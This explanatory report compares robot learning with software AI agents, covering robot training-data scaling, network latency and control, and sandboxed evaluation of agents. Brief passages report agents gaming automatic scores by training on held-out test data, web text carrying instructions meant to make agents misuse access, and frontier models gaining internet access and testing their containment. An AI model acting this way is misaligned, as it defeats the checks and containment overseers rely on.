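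This line would reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours, or somewhere between 1 and 20 million allowing for the rounding of the two coefficients. Nobody can predict human movements perfectly, so the improvement has to slow down before that point. The formula is therefore a good guide to what 40,000 hours would achieve, but a poor one at 100 million.

Ma and colleagues tested whether an hour of video is as useful for training as an hour of robot data. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The model that started with video had a success rate 52.5 per cent higher under familiar conditions and 90 per cent higher under unfamiliar ones. (These are relative increases, so a rise from 40 to 61 per cent would count as 52.5 per cent.) This is surprising, because the robot recordings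 contain exact movements and the video provides only estimates. The video probably helped more because it was more varied. Robots at fixed workstations repeat scripted tasks in a small space, while the people in the videos cook, build and repair things in many different places.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) supports the case for video with a test that kept the amount of robot data fixed. Success on four real tasks rose each time the researchers added video, up to 7,831 hours. With only 20 trials per task, some of the individual gains could be luck, but the overall trend agrees with the other studies.

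Generalist's results are the most impressive in practical terms. On three jobs (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), models with no earlier training succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average. GEN-0 succeeded 64 per cent of the time and GEN-1 99 per cent, and GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each job. The rise from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence that the recordings help. The rise to 99 per cent is harder to interpret because Generalist also improved its training methods and let the robots learn from their own practice. The company says success rates on some other tasks have not reached 99 per cent.

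Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports that the company's next model needed even less data. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded an average of 59 per cent of the time on ten short, simple tasks. With five minutes of demonstrations and a very brief round of training, the average was 83 per cent. A team with access to such a model could teach a robot a simple job in minutes, but the team would still need many trials to find out how reliable the robot was.

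When Generalist compared eight sets of training data, however, it found that quality and variety mattered more than the number of hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also treats variety as something to increase in its own right. A thousand more hours of recordings from the same sewing line may therefore add very little.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how far robots lag behind language models in training data. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. When he wrote in 2025, the largest reported robot dataset contained about one year of recordings, which a company had collected in under a year. At that rate, a robot dataset of equal length would take about 100,000 years to collect.

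The calculation assumes a constant rate of collection, but collection has already sped up. A hundred thousand years of data is about 876 million hours, which would take about 1,700 years to collect at Generalist's rate of 10,000 hours a week, or about 175 years at JD's planned rate of 5 million hours a year. Both companies record people, however, whereas Goldberg was counting data that pairs video with a robot's motor commands.

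Goldberg doubted that video could replace such data. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary footage, and Goldberg didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. The EgoScale results weaken this objection, because the hand positions in that study were also noisy estimates, and adding more of them still improved the robot.

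Reading time may also be a poor guide to how much experience a robot needs, because it measures how much text language models used. A robot could need much more or much less. Many robot models start from a network already trained on internet text and images, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from robot data.

Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work before they are general. Engineers would combine learning with conventional methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, until a robot was reliable enough to sell. The robot would then collect data while doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, collected 22 years of robot data in four years this way, while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so his advice matches the company's business, but the data is real. It is also narrow, since it mostly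 teaches robots about handling parcels.

At a 2025 conference, robotics researchers debated whether data would solve their field, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Goldberg agrees with the enthusiasts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but they disagree about how long that will take and what to do in the meantime.

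### A hundred million hours

Yao Maoqing of AgiBot gave a lower estimate at the Shanghai forum in July 2026, saying the industry might need about 100 million hours of data before robots have their "ChatGPT moment", when a robot can follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks out of the box. Even then, Yao expected a basic success rate of only 70 to 80 per cent on common tasks. Yao predicted that the moment would come in two years, while most of the other speakers said three to five.

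Yao has a commercial interest in a high estimate of how much data the industry needs, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. Yao works for AgiBot and is also chairman and chief executive of Mifeng, a company that grew out of AgiBot and sells training data. The two companies organised the forum.

Suppose the figure is right and all the data has to come from robots. A fleet of 10,000 robots running 16 hours a day for 300 days would record

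10,000 × 16 × 300 = 48 million hours a year,

so it would need about two years. AgiBot had already built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, which makes a fleet of that size possible for a large company. Ten robots on the same schedule would record 48,000 hours a year and need about 2,000 years.

The schedule is optimistic because much of a real fleet's time goes on setting up scenes, repairs and discarded attempts. At 16 hours of recording a day, the 100 robots behind AgiBot World would have produced all 2,976 hours in two days. If people steer the robots, running 10,000 of them for two eight-hour shifts also takes 20,000 operators a day.

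Filming people could supply the same 100 million hours without any robots. If JD found its 600,000 volunteers, each would have to film for about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. At the prices in the EconoTimes report, filming and preparing that much would cost 60 to 80 billion yuan, on the order of ten billion dollars. A few companies and governments could afford that. A small team can't match that volume and would do better to use recordings that others have released.

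### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks thinks that most of this effort goes into collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human skill with the hands depends on touch, which video doesn't record. The skin on the palm side of a hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

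In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one the right way round and took about four times as long.

Brooks also disputes the comparison with language models. In his view, learning from huge datasets succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture what matters in them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs in order to understand speech. Nobody has developed an equivalent way of recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Video, he concludes, "can't possibly be enough". (Brooks's own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete for investment with the humanoids he criticises.)

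The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than this. The woman did light the match, so feeling in her fingertips made her faster and surer but wasn't strictly necessary. Unlike a robot that learns from video, though, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned to handle matches with working fingertips.

The best evidence against Brooks is again EgoScale. Its robot separated one card from a tightly stacked deck, unscrewed small bottle caps, and used a syringe to move liquid from one tube to another. It had no sense of touch and relied on three cameras and the positions of its joints. The videos it learned from recorded no touch either, yet training on more hours of them made it better at tasks for which people rely heavily on their fingertips. Video evidently carries useful information about fingers, because when Zheng and colleagues left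 finger movements out of the training data and kept only wrist movements, the robot often held tools too loosely or closed its hand too early.

But most of the tasks also needed 100 demonstrations on the robot itself, in which an operator had already dealt with the forces involved. With a single robot demonstration, plus 100 human ones recorded with tracking gloves for each object, the best model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt but only 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. One common failure was an unstable grip after the cap had come off, which a sense of touch might prevent. Danfei Xu, who helped lead the EgoScale project, said in Shanghai that human recordings cannot replace robot data, partly because a robot's contact with objects is physically different.

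So Brooks was probably wrong that robots would make almost no progress without touch, but the results don't show that robots can match human hands without it. None of these tasks is as awkward as another of his examples, hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button.

Some developers are trying to record touch as well. Brooks describes a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove. The robot's fingers copy the person's while the sensors record each contact. The company Genesis AI combines data from touch-sensing gloves with video, robot recordings and simulation. If such recordings prove necessary, the millions of hours of plain video will be less useful than their volume suggests, and collecting the missing touch data will again require special equipment.

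## How much does a poor network connection limit a robot?

Another part of the argument against robots is that they have poor access to computer networks and the services on them. This could mean that the connection is too slow or unreliable for controlling the robot, that the robot can't look things up or use online services, or that it can't easily pass on what it has learned to other robots. A robot can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a distant server may be unable to steer a robot in a basement with a weak signal, but the robot can still download a better policy overnight.

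In 2004, when Goertzel proposed teaching an embodied system from databases as well as experience, robots probably had serious problems with looking up knowledge, sharing it and slow control. The best-known project to give robots online knowledge and a way to share it began five years later. Robots can now look things up easily, and differences between their bodies are the main obstacle to sharing. Slow control is the only one of these problems that still depends much on connection quality.

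### RoboEarth and cloud robotics

A team at Eindhoven University of Technology announced RoboEarth in 2009 as a World Wide Web for robots, according to *Smart Cloud* (2019). Its database let robots store and fetch models of objects and "action recipes", which described a task without reference to any particular robot or building. *ElasticROS* (2022) describes a demonstration in which four robots cared for patients in a mock hospital and shared what they had learned through a cloud server. The project's computing platform, Rapyuta, also let robots run heavy calculations on remote machines.

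James Kuffner proposed the term "cloud robotics" in 2010 (*Peer-Assisted Robotic Learning*, 2020). *Semantics for Robotic Mapping, Perception and Interaction* (2021) lists five uses of the cloud for robots that Goldberg and Kehoe later reviewed. Robots could share labelled sensor data, borrow computing power, pool the results of their trials, use open code and hardware designs, and ask a person for help. Most of these work well over a slow connection. Borrowed computing power needs a fast one only if the robot has to wait for the answer before it moves.

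*Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a robot planning model that can call Google Search in the middle of a task. If the robot only needs to find out which bin takes plastic bottles, a two-second search is fast enough.

Identical robots can share a skill by copying a file, but robots with different bodies usually can't. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's On-Device 2, a vision-language-action model small enough to run on a robot's own computer, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Its success rates were 53 per cent on one unfamiliar robot and 76 per cent on another, up from 7 and 33 per cent for the previous version (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026). Skills still transfer only partly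 between different robots, and a faster network would not change that.

### What a tenth of a second costs

Latency is the delay between a robot sensing something and receiving the action computed from it. A controller that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. If the robot sends a camera image to a server and receives the action 100 milliseconds later, the action is five steps late. A robot moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres in that time, which is enough to knock over a cup it is reaching for.

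The network can use only part of the available time, because the model also needs time to compute. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) gives the time budget for a robot that updates its movements every 100 milliseconds, using a model on a cloud processor. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and passing the camera images through standard robot software takes another 6 to 18. That leaves 2 to 24 milliseconds for the trip to the server and back. Reading the cameras directly takes only 1.5 to 3 milliseconds, which leaves at least 17 for the network.

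*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total delay for the vision-language-action model π0 on different computers and connections. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) converts these estimates into whole steps lost at 50 steps a second. The last column shows how far a robot moving at one metre a second would travel during the delay.

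| Where the model runs | Estimated delay | Steps lost | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2 | 5 cm |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 | 1 cm |
| Nearby server, 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 | 3 cm |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 7 cm |
| Cloud, wired and fast | 23.4 ms | 1 | 2 cm |
| Cloud, 4G and slow | 273.4 ms | 13 | 27 cm |

A robot reacts faster when it uses a server over a good connection than when it uses its own computer, because the server's more powerful processor saves more time than the network adds. Using the server is slower than computing on board only over the two 4G connections.

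These estimates assume nearly perfect software. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics card, the program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. Ordinary software can be much slower. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 448 milliseconds for π0 on a Jetson Thor, more than eight times the estimate. The table also leaves out dropped wireless connections, which are dangerous for a robot that has to keep its balance.

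General-purpose language models are slower still. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a legged robot's joints need a command about every 12 milliseconds. The language models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to answer, so the robot would miss 200 to 400 steps between commands. The researchers paused their simulator while the models computed, because many tests would otherwise have failed from the delay alone. Almost all of this delay comes from the model, so a perfect connection would hardly shorten it.

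### A slow planner over a fast controller

One remedy is to let the slow model decide what to do and leave the movements to a small, fast policy on the robot. The model might send "walk forward" every few seconds, while the policy adjusts the legs many times a second. Brooks's robot Allen worked similarly, in that it kept avoiding obstacles whatever its upper layers were doing. In Anthropic's tests, models that mostly failed when controlling the joints directly could complete simple navigation tasks by steering a pretrained walking policy.

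Google split one model between the cloud and the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that the large part runs in a data centre and replies in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turns the reply into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, or about 12 control steps at 50 a second.

A model split between the cloud and a local part can tolerate much longer delays if it is trained for them. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, trained a system to produce the right movement for the current moment even though its cloud part often received an old camera image. Its local part always received the current one. An old image doesn't reliably show where the gripper is now, but it still shows which task the robot is doing, so the training encouraged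 the cloud part to supply the goal and the local part to supply the details.

The researchers tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm takes 20 steps a second. With random delays of up to 40 steps, or two seconds, it succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent without delay. The best rival method succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. On a real arm, an extra second of round-trip time reduced the system's successes in ten trials from 10 to 8 on a static task and from 9 to 7 on a dynamic one. The rival method, which predicts only the robot's own future position, dropped from 10 and 9 successes to zero on both tasks. The difference between the methods is too large to be luck, even with so few trials.

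With this remedy, the part that reacts quickly has to be small. It can correct the grip on a cup that has slipped, but if the robot needs a new plan, it follows the old one until the planner replies. Engineers also have to choose carefully where to divide the model. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's language model on a server and its movement generator on the robot. The server would then have to send the robot a large amount of intermediate data, which would take about 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. Running the whole model on the robot would be faster than dividing it over either connection.

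### Predicting a block of movements

A policy can also predict many movements at once, so the robot doesn't need a new answer for every step. At 50 steps a second, a block of 50 movements lasts one second. Gemini Robotics uses such blocks to move the robot 50 times a second even though each answer takes a quarter of a second.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on a Jetson Thor with optional speed improvements switched off. Each answer was a block of movements and took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds to produce. Dividing that time by the number of movements in the block showed that only 10 of 19 configurations could keep up with LIBERO's 20 steps a second. Long blocks helped a great deal. π0.5 took 4.4 times as long per answer as a model with blocks of 8 movements, but less time per movement, because its blocks contained 50.

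Carrying out movements in long blocks makes a robot slower to react to surprises. In the standard LIBERO test, π0.5 carries out all 50 movements in a block before looking again, so it acts on one set of images for 2.5 seconds. If someone moves a bowl it is meant to pick up just after the block begins, the arm will reach for the empty spot. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, explain that shorter blocks can make the robot jerk, because it changes blocks more often and each new block may follow a different strategy from the last.

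Network delay can have little effect when the scene is still. In an experiment in *vla.cpp* (2026), a real arm carried a cup to a basket in blocks of 25 movements, using four computing setups, two of which added about 161 milliseconds of network delay. The arm grasped the cup and carried it to the basket in all 80 trials, but failed in 27 of them when letting go. Each setup succeeded in 12 to 15 of its 20 trials, but these rates are not a sensitive test of delay because all four setups had the same weakness.

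### Computing while the robot moves

If a robot finishes one block of actions before the next arrives, it has to stand still. To avoid the pause, the model can start computing the next block while the robot is still carrying out the current one. But the new block may not continue smoothly from the old one. If the arm is passing above an obstacle and the new block would take it below, switching immediately would make the arm lurch.

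Black and colleagues solved this with real-time chunking. If the next block takes four steps to compute, the robot will make four more movements from the old block in that time, so the model treats those movements as fixed. It then fills in the rest of the new block to follow on smoothly, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. It also gives some weight to the old block's later movements, so that the robot doesn't change strategy needlessly.

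Researchers tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on two robot arms. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. Testing all the methods they compared took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. The model ran on a separate computer, and the local network added only 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay. When the researchers added another 100 or 200 milliseconds, real-time chunking completed tasks as fast as before. A robot that stopped to wait for each block of actions became steadily slower. Averaging overlapping blocks made the arms shake so badly that it triggered their protective stop.

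Agouzoul found much less tolerance for delay in simulation. With SmolVLA, a small open model, real-time chunking succeeded on LIBERO about 75 per cent of the time without delay but only about 20 per cent with a delay of 20 steps. This is compatible with the results of the real tests, because 20 steps in LIBERO last one second, whereas the longest delays in the real tests were a little over 300 milliseconds. The best method at 20 steps succeeded about 58 per cent of the time. It used a small extra network to correct every movement from the latest image, which again requires a fast controller on the robot.

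Real-time chunking also needs more computing. It increased the time taken to produce each answer by 28 per cent in the tests by Black and colleagues and by 16 per cent in Agouzoul's. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports an increase of 79 per cent for π0.5. Overlapping also does not shorten the delay. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would let a slow cloud server on a 4G connection deliver about 50 answers a second instead of 3.7, but each answer would still be based on an image 273 milliseconds old.

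To compensate for old images, Yang and colleagues predicted how the scene would look when the computing finished. They tested this on a clothes-folding robot with a Jetson Orin, an older and weaker computer than the Thor. With simple overlapping, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials at picking up the cloth, none at folding it and 5 at putting it away. With the prediction and faster software, it succeeded in 10, 8 and 9. With a desktop graphics card and neither change, it succeeded in 10, 7 and 10. The system looks at the scene again when its confidence in the prediction falls, but no system can predict that a person will suddenly pull the shirt away.

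### Models that fit on the robot

The remaining option is to run the model on the robot itself, without a network. Google introduced its first on-device robot model in June 2025. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) gives results for seven new tasks, such as zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each task, the model succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Google's larger model and about 53 per cent for the best earlier on-device model. Running without a network therefore lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points in this test. According to Google DeepMind's description, the 2026 version still has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints.

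Good software can make on-board models much faster. Xu, Tan and their co-authors cut π0.5's time on the Jetson Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds, partly by storing its numbers less precisely. But software for the fastest version existed for only two of the 18 models. Across the 18, the number of parameters explained little of the difference in speed. The number of calculations a model had to do one after another mattered more. One model writes out its movements as 208 separate pieces of text and takes 6.3 seconds, while another of similar size is 53 times faster.

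But when the design stays the same, a larger model runs more slowly. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a Jetson Thor could run π0, which has 2.7 billion parameters, 19 times a second, but would run an enlarged version with 16.7 billion only 2.1 times a second. A data-centre processor could run a version with 81 billion parameters 9.6 times a second. If a robot needs a model that large to react well, it will need a connection to a server.

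A more powerful on-board computer uses more energy. A Jetson Orin draws up to 50 watts, a Jetson Thor up to 130 and an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card up to 450. Yang and colleagues calculated that replacing an Orin with the desktop card can cut a robot's battery life to a sixth. This is a serious drawback for a walking robot but hardly matters for an arm on a bench, which can plug into the wall.

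### Robots that can't wait

A network connection would hardly limit a small AGI project, which would most likely use a robot arm on a bench, connected by cable to a desktop computer beside it. The connection adds perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds of delay, the robot can search the web, and its owners can download policies and recordings that others have released. The network still somewhat limits mobile robots that have to work where the signal is poor, because they must use smaller models or react more slowly.

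The more lasting problem is that a robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes a response. Black and colleagues point out that a slow language model annoys its user, while a slow robot may spill hot coffee in someone's lap. A software agent can often take five seconds to choose its next command because the file it is editing will still be there, but a robot that takes five seconds to respond to a stumble will have already fallen. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form: the largest models can plan for a robot but are too slow to control its reflexes, and a better network connection would do little to change that.

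## What do software agents gain from internet services, and what limits them?

A program can copy a software agent's whole environment, let hundreds of agents work in separate copies and then delete the copies. For research, this is a bigger advantage than being able to wait, and it doesn't require the internet. Internet services give an agent information and things to do, but outsiders mostly can't copy or reset them, so an agent that acts on live services loses much of the speed that makes software attractive.

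### One round in software

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better at fixing faulty programs. For each task, the team prepares an environment containing the faulty program, the tools for running it and a written request. It also writes tests that only a fixed program should pass, and keeps them where the agent can't see them. A computer makes a copy of the environment for each attempt, and an agent works in each copy. When an agent finishes, the computer runs the tests and records a pass or a failure. It then deletes the copy, along with any damage the agent did.

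| Step | Software agent | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare the starting state | Copy some files | Arrange the objects, usually by hand |
| Run the attempts | As many at once as the team can rent computers for | One at a time per robot |
| Check the result | Run the tests | A person, or a less reliable automatic judge |
| Restore the starting state | Delete the copy | Put everything back and repair what broke |
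| Change the system | Edit the code or train a new model | The same, and sometimes fit new hardware |

In practice the round takes longer than the table suggests. The nonprofit METR measures how well AI systems complete software tasks on their own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in all. These take about a day in theory, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because METR first has to learn how the new model behaves, the computing set-up breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious successes.

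The self-resetting robot arm in the AutoEval experiment ran about 850 trials in a day, so the best robots are no longer far behind software agents in the number of attempts. But the arm was opening and closing a drawer, while many of METR's tasks take a skilled person hours. METR could also finish its attempts sooner by renting more computers. Most of the delay comes from human work, and a team that keeps testing its own agent on the same tasks wouldn't have to redo all of it each time.

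Software experiments are also slow when they consist of training an AI model, as much of the research towards AGI does. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI systems and human experts open-ended problems of this kind, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre processor. A researcher who needs the result of one training run to plan the next has to wait for it, even if other processors are free.

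### What agents can do by late 2026

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a predicted 50 per cent chance of success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

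A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62.

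Agents have also become good at learning the rules of an environment they haven't seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 per cent when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels.

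This result weakens the idea that a system without a body must always need far more experience than a person. But the model had already trained on an enormous amount of data, and the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which is why ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI. The two evaluations cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while human players received roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

TasteVal comes closer to the work of an AGI project, because it measures how well a system chooses experiments. The system describes an experiment in words, and another AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and compared the system with the best human attempt at each task. A system that reaches a given score in half the computing time that expert needs is twice as efficient.

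Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring how much computing they took, doubles about every 14.6 months and shows no such acceleration. So the models have recently improved mainly by reaching good results sooner.

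### Why checking matters as much as speed

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993.

With a perfect checker, the team is almost certain to get a solution. If the checker also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong answers, it will accept on average 5 right answers and about 25 wrong ones, so five-sixths of the accepted answers are wrong. Running ten times as many attempts gives about 50 right answers and 250 wrong ones, which is the same proportion. If the team trains the next version of the agent on the accepted answers, it will mostly learn mistakes.

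Mathematics has the best checkers. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it hardly ever accepts a wrong one. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written for the checker, is the one they meant. Checkers also help agents work together, because once a proof has been checked, other agents can build on the result without reading the proof or trusting its author.

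In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth, and a computer checked the proof. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a hundred years of work in under four days. A robotics team would need 10,000 robots to get as many hours of practice in that time.

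It is less clear how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the idea and the agents did the enormous amount of work needed to carry it out. That would still be an impressive use of speed and checking, but weaker evidence that agents can find such ideas themselves.

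Broader measurements also suggest that checkable feedback matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress and finds clear acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The acceleration began with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. At about that time, developers also started training models more heavily by trial and reward, which is easiest when a program can mark the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This would make sense if the gains depend on repeated attempts and checking, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on that measure.

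Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost more than half their efficiency, but with so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

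An agent may find a way to get a good automatic score without doing the task. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the data reserved for measuring progress. METR searches its results for such cases both automatically and by hand, and several people then review whatever it flags. Because people have to keep checking the scores, automatic scoring saves less human time than it seems to.

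### Work that is hard to score

Models do worse when nobody can write down in advance what a right answer looks like. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Graders marked the results by hand. No model met the standard expected of employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

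In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a serious problem for speed, because a team without an automatic test would want the model to judge its own attempts.

The gap may be closing quickly. Only a few weeks before, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which the best models scored 65 per cent. If both rounds were marked the same way, the leading score rose 17 points.

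METR found a similar pattern when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", though, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

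Expert opinion only partly replaces the missing test. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It included only cases where people agreed, but still estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An agent trained on such judgements would get a much noisier signal than one trained with a proof checker, and each judgement takes an expert's time. Research planning resembles robotics in its need for human judgement, since somebody often has to look at the result of a robot's attempt and decide whether it succeeded.

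The gap is also large inside the companies that build the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both kinds of measurement can be sound, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas an employee's request often depends on earlier conversations and on code the agent has never seen. But a project that plans around the 27-hour figure will probably be disappointed when its tasks are vague.

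AI systems also seem weak at producing new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted in TasteVal, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the research literature. Most followed a known recipe or combined several known methods. None of the human solutions contained an invented component either, so a 40-hour budget may favour using known methods. The human experts handled noisy results better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

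### Acting on the live internet

Etzioni's softbot worked on networks that were mostly open to any program with an account. Many websites now try to keep automated visitors out. They show puzzles meant to be easy only for people, limit how many pages one visitor can request, require a phone number or forbid automated use in their terms. The sites have good reasons, since automated visitors use computing power, ignore advertisements and sometimes commit fraud. Some services offer an official connection for programs, usually with a fee and a limit on use. These barriers also apply to robots that go online.

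A live website is also a bad place for repeated trials, because an agent can't take back an email or a purchase and the site may change between trials. If a shop changes its pages after one version of an agent is tested, the next version takes a different test, as happens with robot policies when somebody moves the camera. The team can build a private copy of the shop and reset it as often as they like, but the copy has no real customers, stock or fraud checks. Unlike a copied file system, which is still a real file system, the copied shop is a simulation that contains only what its makers put in.

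Live internet access can also spoil a measurement by letting the agent find the answers online. The agents and experts in TasteVal could use the internet, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to write tasks with no published solutions and keep them secret.

Security is the most serious difficulty. An agent that reads web pages and messages will encounter text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to make it misuse its access. The agent can also do harm without outside instructions, by making a mistake or pursuing its goal in a harmful way. Damage done on the internet affects other people, whereas damage in a closed environment disappears when the environment is deleted.

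OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a change it made after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also says that its strongest models continually test the containment. During training, OpenAI's frontier models therefore have less internet access than a robot connected to Wi-Fi.

Software agents can therefore avoid either of robots' two handicaps, but seldom both at once. They can run fast trials in a private environment, but it lacks live services, and trials on the live internet are slower, riskier and harder to repeat.

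### Services, text or private practice?

The original argument counts robots' poor connections as a handicap, which implies that network access explains much of software agents' success. Three things could explain why these agents have done so well by 2026: using internet services, training on text written by people, and practising in private environments with automatic scoring. No experiment has cleanly separated their effects, but some well-known systems had one without the others.

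| System | Live internet services | Training on human text | Practice with automatic scoring | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etzioni's softbot | Yes | No | No | A narrow range of file and search jobs |
| Go programs that learn by playing themselves | No | No | Yes | Better than any person at one game |
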